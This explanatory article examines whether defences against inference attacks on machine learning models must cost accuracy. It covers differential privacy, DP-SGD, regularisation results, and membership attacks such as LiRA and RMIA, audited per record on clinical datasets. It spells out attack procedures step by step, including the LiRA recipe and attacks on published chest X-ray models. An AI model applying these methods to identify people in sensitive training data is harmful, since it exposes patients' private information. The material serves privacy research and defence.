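# The privacy-utility trade-off in machine learning: whether protection against inference attacks must cost accuracy

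## Inference attacks, differential privacy and the claim that protection costs accuracy

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm tunes the parameters until the function's outputs match a collection of known examples. Many of these collections contain information about people, such as their illnesses, purchases, photographs and messages. Because the parameters depend on the training records, someone who studies the model can sometimes recover the records or infer facts about the people in them. Researchers call an attempt to do this an inference attack.

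People commonly expect defences against inference attacks to make a model's predictions worse. This is the privacy-utility trade-off. In most studies, "utility" means accuracy, the share of new cases that the model gets right. If this is always true, anyone who trains a model on sensitive records has to give up some accuracy to protect the people in them.

### What a model returns and what an attacker wants

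Suppose a hospital trains a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, on the records of 4,000 leukaemia patients. Each record holds a patient's age, sex, blood counts, a few genetic markers and the diagnosed type of leukaemia. For a new patient, the classifier returns a label, which is the most likely of three types, and usually a vector of confidences with one probability per type, such as 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02.

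Even when a doctor needs only a model's predicted label, an attacker may be able to use the confidence scores to infer whether a record was in the training data, because models often behave differently on those records than on new ones. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) turned this into a general method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained "shadow models", which imitated the target but had known training records. They then trained a second model on the shadow models' outputs to tell from a confidence vector whether a record had been in the training data. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models built with Google's commercial service and 74% against those built with Amazon's, all trained on 10,000 retail records. Random guessing would score 50%. The attack's accuracy was over 70% on hospital discharge data from Texas.

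Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in the training data. For the leukaemia classifier, finding that a patient's record was in the training set amounts to a diagnosis, because the set contains only leukaemia patients. If the hospital had trained on a mix of all its patients, the same attack would reveal much less, which is why Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, ranks membership below other disclosures. Hospitals are still a difficult case because their datasets are often small. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that small cohorts often lead to high memorisation, meaning that a model's prediction on a training example depends strongly on whether that example was in the training set.

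Membership inference is one of four attacks that matter here.

| Attack | What the attacker knows beforehand | What the attacker wants | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record, and roughly what the population looks like | Whether the record was in the training data | Was Anna among the 4,000? |
| Attribute inference | Part of a person's record | The missing part | Which genetic marker does Anna carry, given her age, sex and diagnosis? |
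| Property inference | Rival guesses about the make-up of the whole training set | Which guess is right | Were 40% of the patients women, or 60%? |
| Reconstruction | Anything from general background to every training record except one | A training record, or a close copy | What does Anna's full record contain? |

Attacks also vary separately in what the attacker can see. With black-box access, the attacker sends queries and receives labels or confidences, as through a web form. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, as any clinic would if the hospital sent out the model file. Some attackers also see the intermediate updates from training. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) defines all these attacks as games in which a challenger trains a model and an attacker then makes a guess, so each definition has to state the attacker's knowledge, access and goal.

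An attacker with a good membership test can also carry out attribute inference, by trying Anna's record with each possible genetic marker and keeping the version that tests positive. Trying every combination of every field would be reconstruction, but Domingo-Ferrer points out that the number of combinations grows so fast that, with 64 bits of unknown content, the search is as infeasible as guessing a cryptographic key. Resistance to one attack does not always bring resistance to another. For every ordered pair of risks they studied, Salem and colleagues either proved that security against the first implies security against the second or showed that no such general rule exists.

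Attribute and property inference can succeed because the model works. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied models that recommend doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and showed that an attacker with the model and some demographic facts about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. Shokri and colleagues observe that if a model has learned a real link between visible traits and genes, the link holds for the whole population, including people whose records were not used to train the model. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks*, similarly say that property inference attacks are hard to distinguish from the main purpose of statistical learning, which is to capture statistical properties.

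### Differential privacy

Most talk of a trade-off has one defence in view. Differential privacy, or DP, is a guarantee about the training algorithm. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record: the hospital's 4,000 patients, and the same patients without Anna. The training algorithm M makes some random choices, so each dataset leads to a range of possible models with different probabilities. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

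$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Anna's presence can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ.

The inequality directly limits attackers. Let S be the set of models that would lead some attacker to declare that Anna was in the data. If the attacker has a 0.1% chance of declaring this when she was not, then at ε = 1 the chance of declaring it when she was is at most about 0.27%, ignoring δ. At ε = 8 the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the inequality allows almost certain identification. A small ε therefore guarantees strong protection, but a large one may guarantee very little.

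The allowance δ has to be tiny. An algorithm that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition even at ε = 0, and with δ = 1/4,000 it would expose an average of one of the hospital's patients per run. Abadi and colleagues therefore recommend a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Differential privacy's guarantee holds for every record, however unusual, and against attackers with any side information. Salem and colleagues describe the corresponding game as a worst-case version of membership inference, in which the attacker chooses both the dataset and the target record. The guarantee does not cover facts about the group. For example, the share of women among 4,000 patients barely changes when one patient leaves, so a differentially private algorithm can still reveal that share.

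### One step of DP-SGD

In ordinary training, a loss function measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, takes a random batch of examples, averages their gradients, moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times. DP-SGD, the method of Abadi and colleagues, changes the averaging step.

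The algorithm first computes the gradient gᵢ of each example in the batch separately. It then clips each one to a maximum length C:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert_2/C\right)} .$$

A gradient shorter than C stays as it is. One ten times too long shrinks to a tenth, with its direction unchanged. After clipping, Anna's record can move the sum of the gradients by at most C. The algorithm adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by the batch size L, and updates the parameters θ with a step size η:

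$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g .$$

Each training step leaks a little information about the data, and an accounting method adds up the leakage into a total ε. The total depends heavily on the method. For 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, while the accounting of Abadi and colleagues gave ε ≈ 1.26. The training run and its noise are the same in both cases, so part of the apparent trade-off between privacy and accuracy in older work came from loose proofs.

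*Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) describes the harm to accuracy as bias plus noise. Clipping causes the bias because it most reduces the influence of the patients with the longest gradients, who tend to be the ones the model still gets badly wrong. The noise has to be large enough to mask any possible record, including records far more unusual than any the hospital holds.

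If the hospital's model has a million parameters, σ = 4 and each batch contains 40 patients, the noise vector has a length of about 4,000C (σC times the square root of a million). The 40 clipped gradients add up to at most 40C, so in a single step the noise is about a hundred times as long as the longest possible signal. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels, while the signal accumulates. With four million patients and batches still 1% of the dataset, the signal could reach 40,000C while the noise stayed the same, so the accuracy lost to privacy protection depends heavily on the size of the dataset.

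### Three claims under one name

Researchers often present the trade-off as unavoidable. Zhao, Kaafar and Kourtellis (2020), in *Not one but many Tradeoffs*, call it "intrinsic" and "inherent". *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, applies the word "inherently" to the loss that noise and clipping cause. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, tested three defences for models from which a provider has deleted some records on request, and reported a "fundamental trade-off between privacy protection and model accuracy". Another survey, *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), is more careful, stating that "every defense trades exposed information against accuracy, fidelity, computation, or applicability". By that description, a defence could require more computing time without reducing accuracy.

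Other recent papers report avoiding the trade-off. *FISGuard* (2026) defends fine-tuned language models against an attack that infers membership from training gradients, and reports that the defence "does not incur substantial degradation in model utility". *TIER* (2026) claims a "Pareto-dominant profile", meaning that it does better than its rivals on at least one measure and worse on none. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) has "Non-Degrading" in its subtitle and treats the trade-off as "inherent to DP", and so as a problem for other methods.

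Much of this disagreement is about different propositions. At least three go under the one name:

- The blanket claim: every protected model is less accurate than the best unprotected one.
- The frontier claim: among the best achievable combinations of protection and accuracy, more protection never comes with more accuracy.
- The practical claim: the defences now available cost accuracy when people use them.

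*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) reports several counterexamples to the claim that protection always costs accuracy. The researchers trained a network on Purchase100, a standard benchmark of shopping records, with and without various defences, and attacked each version. The AUC in the table is the probability that the attack scores a random member of the training records above a random non-member, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

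| Training method | Test accuracy | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.54% | 57.27% |
| Early stopping | 89.58% | 55.07% |
| Weak regularisation | 89.34% | 53.25% |
| Moderate regularisation | 88.37% | 52.22% |
| Weak regularisation with 25% dropout | 87.14% | 51.87% |
| Strong regularisation | 76.16% | 50.92% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2.38 | 61.21% | 50.36% |

Regularisation here means a penalty on large parameters, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Both discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. With weak regularisation, the model became both more accurate and harder to attack.

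Protection does not always cost accuracy, even when it comes with a proven guarantee. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) reports that differentially private models had higher test accuracy than their non-private counterparts on some datasets. These datasets had about as many features as examples, so an ordinary model can memorise its training data, and the privacy noise happened to limit this memorisation.

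A defender of the blanket claim can reply that these baselines were poor, because a competent engineer would have regularised the "unprotected" model anyway to improve its accuracy. That is a fair complaint about many published comparisons, but it makes the blanket claim trivial. If the best unprotected model may include any technique that improves accuracy, whatever its effect on privacy, then the claim is only that no model is more accurate than the most accurate one.

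The counterexample does not refute the other two claims. The undefended Purchase100 model was not on the frontier, since another model beat it on both privacy and accuracy, so the comparison is not evidence about trade-offs between models that are on the frontier. The bottom row of the table supports the practical claim, because DP-SGD reduced the attack's success to nearly the level of guessing but also lowered accuracy by 26 points.

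Much other work on differential privacy also supports the practical claim. Domingo-Ferrer describes "two-digit drops in model accuracy" at meaningful settings. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, find the loss unacceptable when ε is small and the guarantee meaningless when ε is large. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that in an earlier comparison by Jayaraman and Evans, settings that reduced accuracy only slightly gave little effective privacy, while settings with strong privacy produced useless models. In the warfarin study, differential privacy stopped the attack, but Fredrikson and colleagues judged the resulting risk of adverse outcomes for patients too high.

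Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) write in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* that differential privacy requires "a large loss in utility or a large dataset", so a large dataset can be an alternative to a large loss in utility. The loss is also shrinking. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 56.4% accuracy for DP-SGD at ε = 1 and 82.96% for a new method at the same ε. The same type of network exceeds 95% without privacy protection, so a gap of at least 12 points remains, down from nearly 39.

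### Where the frontier is flat

The frontier claim needs different treatment, because it is close to true by definition. Fix a measure of leakage and a measure of accuracy, and let A\*(ℓ) be the best accuracy that any training method T can reach while leaking no more than ℓ:

$$A^*(\ell)=\max\{\text{accuracy}(T)\;:\;\text{leakage}(T)\le \ell\}.$$

Raising ℓ only adds methods to choose from, so A\* can never fall as protection loosens, and no experiment could show otherwise. If someone finds a method that leaks less and is more accurate than the best known one, the old method was not on the frontier. The slope of the curve is still an open question, and it determines how many correct diagnoses the hospital loses when it tightens protection. It loses none where the curve is flat and more where the curve is steep.

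The idea of a privacy-utility curve predates the current debate. Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor (2011), in *Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases*, sought to bound the utility possible at a given level of privacy, and the privacy possible at a given level of utility, when an organisation releases data. *Privacy Against Brute-Force Inference Attacks* (2019) derives the exact curve for an attacker who guesses a secret one candidate at a time. The best achievable utility is a concave, piecewise linear function of the permitted leakage. Because the curve also never falls, any flat stretch must include the end where the most leakage is permitted, so reducing leakage lowers utility least when protection is weak and most near perfect secrecy. In the special case where the released data never change the order in which the attacker would try the candidates, the whole curve is flat and full utility is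 available at zero leakage.

The Purchase100 figures have roughly the concave shape. Going from early stopping to moderate regularisation lowered the attack's AUC by almost three points and accuracy by about one. Going on to strong regularisation lowered the AUC by little more than another point, but accuracy fell by twelve. (An AUC averages over all records, so it may understate the risk to the most exposed people.) *ContextLeak* (2025) found a plateau in another setting, where a language model answers using private examples in its prompt. Under a noisy-voting defence, utility rose sharply until the measured ε reached about 0.4 and then stagnated. An operator running that system at a higher ε could presumably have reduced it to 0.4 with almost no loss of utility, although utility remained below that of the unprotected system.

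There is also reason to expect that, over some ranges, stronger privacy protection reduces accuracy little or not at all. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) adds noise to a model's predictions according to how much they would vary between possible training sets. Stable predictions need hardly any noise, so the paper describes "win-win" scenarios between robust learning and privacy. Its guarantee applies only when users can query the model without access to its parameters, so it does not cover a hospital that releases them.

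All these measured curves are lower bounds on the frontier. Each shows that a certain combination of privacy and accuracy is achievable, but a later method may do better, as the CIFAR-10 results illustrate. Zhao and colleagues found that implementations with the same formal guarantee differed in accuracy and in resistance to real attacks, depending on whether the noise was added to the data, the training or the finished parameters. A steep curve from a single method is therefore weak evidence that the frontier itself is steep, which can only be established by a proof.

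*An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) proves that, for one class of learning problems, an accurate model must carry information about which records it was trained on. The amount is proportional to the number of records once the data have about as many dimensions as there are records. How much of this information reaches an attacker depends on what the attacker can see. The paper constructs two learners whose models carry equal amounts of it. In one setting with a million records, the differences in loss between members and non-members carry at most 300 bits for one learner and, on some data, at least 125,000 bits for the other.

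For DP-SGD itself, Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, analysed a single pass through shuffled data with M updates. Let κ be the greatest distance between the error rates that the best attacker can achieve and those of random guessing. They proved that

$$\sigma \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \kappa \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt 8}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi\ln M}}\right).$$

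For 1,000 updates, this means that either σ is at least 0.27 or some attacker can reduce both the false positive and false negative rates to about 28%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A σ of 0.27 is far below the σ = 4 of the accounting example, but in their experiments that much noise already reduced accuracy substantially. They write that the limit is "not inherent to DP-SGD as an algorithm". It follows from the standard assumption that the attacker sees every noisy update. If a hospital releases only its finished classifier, an attacker sees much less.

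## Measuring leakage: the average record and the most exposed record

The Purchase100 comparison scored each defence by an attack's AUC, which averages over all the shoppers in the dataset. A model can score well even if an attacker can identify a handful of shoppers with near certainty. Anyone who measures leakage therefore has to decide whose leakage counts and how many mistakes the attacker may make, because these choices can change whether a defence looks private.

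### Accuracy, AUC and false positives

A membership attack usually scores each record and labels it a member if the score is above a threshold. To test the attack, researchers run it on an equal mix of training records and other records. Its accuracy is the share of records it labels correctly, which would be 50% for random guessing.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses two imaginary attacks to show that average accuracy is a poor measure of leakage. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first is a threat to anyone.

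The simplest real membership attack had a similar problem. It labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is low. Against a network that classified 92% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, it was 60% accurate. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it ranked as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it labelled non-members, it was right every time. A similar attack on the hospital's classifier could show that some people were not in the leukaemia data, but it could not show that anyone was.

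Two rates separate these abilities. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker declares members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker declares members. A stricter threshold for declaring membership lowers both. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. More than half of that area comes from false positive rates above 50%, where being declared a member is very weak evidence of membership. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

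Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can be too high when members are rare. Suppose an attacker tests 400,000 people, of whom 4,000 are in the hospital's training data, with an attack that has a true positive rate of 4% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker flags 160 members and 396 non-members, so only 29% of the people flagged are members. If the false positive rate were 0.001%, the attacker would flag about four non-members, and 98% of the people flagged would be members.

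Precision is the share of accusations that are right. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured it for an attacker who has to choose the threshold without seeing the target model's training data. They assumed that 1% of the candidates were members and aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. Average precision was about 95% against a standard CIFAR-10 model, 67% against a model with stronger measures against overfitting, and 49% against one that had those measures and also started from a pretrained network. An attack with low precision can still do harm. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) proposes asking whether the attack significantly changes what the attacker already believed. At 29% precision, an accusation is far from proof, but it raises the probability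 that someone has leukaemia data on file from 1% to 29%.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single loss threshold works badly because some records are harder to predict than others. A typical patient gets a confident prediction whether or not the model trained on that patient's record, while an unusual patient may get one only if it did. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) accounts for this by estimating, for each record, how the model would behave if it had trained on that record and if it had not. To test whether Anna's record was in the hospital's data, the attacker proceeds as follows.

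1. Draw many random training sets from similar data and train a reference model on each. Half of the sets include Anna's record.
2. Give Anna's record to every reference model and note the confidence p that each assigns to her true diagnosis. Convert it to φ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), because raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a normal curve.
3. Fit one normal curve to the values from models trained with Anna's record and another to the values from models trained without it. This gives two means and two variances.
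4. Give Anna's record to the hospital's model, convert its confidence in the same way, and compare how likely the result is under each curve:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\varphi_{\text{obs}};\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\varphi_{\text{obs}};\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

The attacker declares Anna a member if Λ is above a threshold. Suppose the models trained with her record average 4 on the converted scale, those trained without it average 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the hospital's model is 98% confident in her diagnosis, the converted value is 3.89, which is about six times as likely under the "in" curve as under the other. For a typical patient whose averages are 4.1 and 4.0, the same 98% confidence gives a ratio close to 1 and reveals almost nothing about whether the patient's record was used in training.

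A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that a likelihood ratio gives the highest possible true positive rate at any chosen false positive rate. LiRA only approximates this ideal, since it uses fitted normal curves and a single number from each model. It was still far better than earlier attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models:

| Attack | Accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
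|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Attack that makes confident guesses only about outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack on outliers had the lowest accuracy of the four but found many more members than the two attacks above it. A defence tested only with a loss threshold could therefore appear to stop confident identification completely when it had not.

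LiRA's main drawback is that it requires training many reference models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most datasets, although the same models can be used to attack many target records. They also described an "offline" version that uses only models trained without the target record, so the attacker can train them before choosing a target. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's.

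*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced RMIA, an attack that needs much less computation. RMIA divides the target model's confidence on Anna's record by the average confidence of the reference models, then does the same for many random records from the population. Anna's membership score is the share of these records whose ratio is lower than hers by a set factor. The population records provide a baseline that LiRA has to get from extra models. With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA reached an AUC of 68.6%, compared with 53.2% for offline LiRA. With 254 reference models, the full versions of RMIA and LiRA reached 72.3% and 72.0%. An attacker with little computing power can therefore infer membership almost as well on average as one with hundreds of models, although more models still help at very low false positive rates.

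### One record over many training runs

The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is still an average over people. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) demonstrate the problem with a thought experiment called "name and shame". A mechanism checks whether Anna's record is in the training data, outputs 1 if it is and 0 if it is not, and ignores everyone else. It would be useless as a classifier, and it would expose Anna completely while protecting everyone else perfectly.

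If researchers test any attack on this mechanism in the usual way, over a set D of members and non-members, then

$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;\text{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}.$$

In a test on the hospital's 4,000 patients and 4,000 other people, the attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.0125 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would find at most 0.1125% of members, which looks like excellent protection. Testing on twice as many people would halve the excess and make the mechanism look even better, without reducing Anna's exposure.

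The remedy is to calculate the two rates for one record at a time. Let the training set D_in vary at random, train a model f on it, and let A(f, x) be the attack's score for a fixed record x. With a threshold T_x chosen for that record,

$$\text{TPR}_x=\Pr[A(f,x)>T_x\mid x\in D_{\text{in}}],\qquad \text{FPR}_x=\Pr[A(f,x)>T_x\mid x\notin D_{\text{in}}].$$

These probabilities are taken over many possible training runs rather than many people. For Anna under name and shame, the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 0%.

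Aerni and colleagues compared the two kinds of measurement on CIFAR-10 networks with no defence. Over the whole dataset, LiRA identified about 4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers then used 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 images, to calculate the rates for each image separately. At the same false positive rate, LiRA identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time when it was in the training data.

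The most exposed images included people labeled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land. Exposure fell quickly further down the ranking. When the researchers pooled the 500 most exposed images, the true positive rate was 63%, so even an audit of the most exposed 1% of the dataset would have understated the exposure of the single worst image.

Training 20,000 models for each defence is impractical. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a single record gives one false alarm per thousand models trained without it, so even a rough estimate takes thousands of models. Aerni and colleagues instead insert canaries, records designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones, and pool the results over the canaries alone. When the canaries were 500 images with random wrong labels, 64 networks were enough to closely approximate the attack's success on the most exposed image.

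The canaries have to suit both the data and the defence. Hundreds of canary images of boats on land would teach the network that boats can be on land, so each would be less exposed than a single such image. Mislabelled examples make poor canaries for a defence that ignores labels during training. Aerni and colleagues used canaries chosen to suit each case to retest five defences, including four that their designers had presented as protecting privacy.

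Canaries show how exposed a record could be, but not which real people are exposed. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) presents a way to find them that takes less computation. The method estimates each record's risk from its position relative to the other data and the model's error on that record. The resulting rankings match those of attacks that use reference models.

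### Patients in seven clinical datasets

CIFAR-10 contains no sensitive information, and medical data might behave differently. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) audited models for seven clinical datasets: two collections of chest X-rays, and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. The datasets ranged from about 16,500 skin photographs to 418,000 emergency records.

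For each dataset the researchers trained 200 target models on random halves of the patients, using standard methods to prevent overfitting. For every record they then fitted the same two normal curves as LiRA does and calculated a separate AUC:

$$\text{AUC}_x=\Phi\big((\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}})/s\big),$$

where s is the square root of the sum of the two curves' variances and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. This is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. With the invented figures above, Anna's AUC would be 0.92 and the typical patient's 0.53. Many patients had several records, and since recognising any one of them gives the patient away, each patient's score was the highest among that patient's records.

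In all seven datasets, the usual aggregate AUC was close to that of random guessing, but the attack was highly successful against a small group of patients, in some cases nearly perfect. The aggregate true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01% did not reveal these patients either. Some patients stayed exposed even when the attacker had only part of their record, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs in the emergency data, or one of the twelve signals in an electrocardiogram.

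The share of highly exposed patients rose steeply in larger and more accurate models. These are the results for skin photographs:

| Network | Image width and height | Share with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network (WRN-28-2) | 64 pixels | None |
| Larger residual network (WRN-40-4) | 64 pixels | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 |
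| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 128 pixels | 1 in 10 |

Knolle and colleagues describe this as an effect of model capacity. But the largest jump came between two vision transformers of the same type, when the images became more detailed, so the number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also used the training settings they had tuned for the small network for every model, and better settings might have changed the results for the large ones. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so each photograph counts as a separate patient.

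For skin conditions, the large networks increased exposure but were also much better at diagnosis. For one of the chest X-ray collections, exposure was lower overall but also rose with network size. Choosing a vision transformer over a residual network for those X-rays would have exposed more patients and made diagnosis less accurate.

Some groups of patients were overrepresented among the most exposed records. In the emergency data, records from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% as in the whole dataset. Records from Black patients were 31% more common and those from patients with cancer 18% more common. Among the mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common in the most exposed 1%, although the models were trained only to estimate breast density and were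 not given the tumour findings. Images of extremely dense breasts were between eight and nine times as common.

Small groups tended to be over-represented among the most exposed records, but the correlation between group size and exposure was only weak to moderate, so other factors must matter. Differences between racial groups in the mammography data probably reflect differences in breast density. An average can hide who bears the risk as well as how large it is.

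Knolle and colleagues also attacked two published chest X-ray models, using RMIA with a third published model as the only reference. The attacks needed no training and reached aggregate AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. In this test the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so the attacks may have succeeded partly because the hospitals' images differ. *Leak It* (2026) raises a similar objection to tests on large language models, where an aggregate AUC may largely measure how different the member and non-member texts are. It also finds that an attacker can extract particular training documents from a model even when the aggregate AUC is close to that of a baseline that never uses the model. An average can therefore overstate what a model leaks about most records and also miss the few it leaks in full.

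### How firm the figures for single records are

An AUC of 0.95 for one patient is a weaker result than the 99.9% for the most exposed CIFAR-10 image. If the two normal curves have equal width, an AUC of 0.95 means a true positive rate of 50% at 1% false positives, and of about 22% at 0.1%. The attacker would have a good chance of confirming that the patient was in the data, but would often be unable to tell.

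Chance alone cannot explain the high scores. With 100 models trained on a record and 100 trained without it, the score of a record that leaks nothing has a standard error of about 0.04. The highest score among several hundred thousand such records would probably be below 0.7.

The way researchers draw the training sets is a more serious concern. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that reference models usually train on overlapping subsets of one fixed pool of data. Such models resemble one another more than models trained on fresh samples from the population would. This makes the two normal curves too narrow, so the record looks easier to recognise than it is. If each training set contains a fraction r of the pool, the simplest correction divides the measured variances by 1 − r. In experiments on census records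 and medical images, the uncorrected average AUC was too high, and the error grew with r.

Knolle's and Aerni's teams both trained models on random halves of a fixed dataset, so r was 0.5. The simple correction would reduce a measured AUC of 0.95 to about 0.88. For the most exposed CIFAR-10 image, assuming curves of equal width, it would reduce the true positive rate from 99.9% to about 90%. The correction can overshoot, as it did on the census records, because part of the variation between models comes from random choices in training rather than the data. The measured shares of highly exposed patients may therefore be too high, but this bias is much too small to explain the gap between the most exposed records and the average.

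Jälkö and colleagues found another problem with the usual aggregate figures, which apply one threshold to every record. A false positive rate of 0.1% is then only an average, and the rate for a particular non-member may be far higher or lower. In their experiments, using a single threshold made the attack look stronger than its true average over records. Rescaling each record's scores by its own "out" curve before pooling them removed most of the error.

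Predicting which records need protection is also hard. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole LiRA procedure 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seeds. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one repetition but only 367 in all 12. The full ranking of images by exposure was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between repetitions, and most images that dropped out of the top 1% stayed close to it. An organisation that wanted to remove or shield its most exposed records would therefore do better to include a large group from the top of the ranking than to rely on the records flagged by a single attack.

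### What ε allows an attacker to do

Differential privacy does not depend on finding the exposed records, because its guarantee covers every one of them. In terms of an attacker's true and false positive rates for Anna's record, the definition becomes

$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta .$$

Applying the definition to the models that would lead the attacker to declare her absent gives a second limit:

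$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}\,(1-\delta-\text{FPR}).$$

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives both limits, and *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that together they are equivalent to the original definition. Each rate is for a single record, measured over the randomness of training, as in a per-record audit. Name and shame fails this test because a true positive rate of 100% with no false positives requires δ = 1.

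At ε = 8 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the first inequality gives 298%, which sets no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100%, and the second gives 99.97%. Judging by these bounds alone, a model with ε = 8 could be almost as revealing as name and shame.

The true limit is often much lower, because a single pair of ε and δ describes an algorithm incompletely. An algorithm that adds Gaussian noise satisfies the definition for infinitely many pairs, with a smaller δ for every larger ε. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which studies the protection of the 2020 US census, notes that the meaning of the guarantee depends on the whole curve of pairs. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises such a curve with one number, μ. Under this guarantee, telling whether Anna's record was in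 the data is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. The limits are then

$$\text{TPR}\le\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})+\mu\big),\qquad \text{AUC}\le\Phi\big(\mu/\sqrt2\big).$$

The table compares the two kinds of limit for δ = 10⁻⁵. The values of μ up to ε = 6 come from that paper, and the last value follows from the same conversion.

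| ε | μ | TPR limit at 0.1% false positives, from ε and δ alone | TPR limit at 0.1% false positives, from μ | AUC limit, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.74% | 0.48% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.74 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 40% | 3.8% | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 7.7% | 0.88 |

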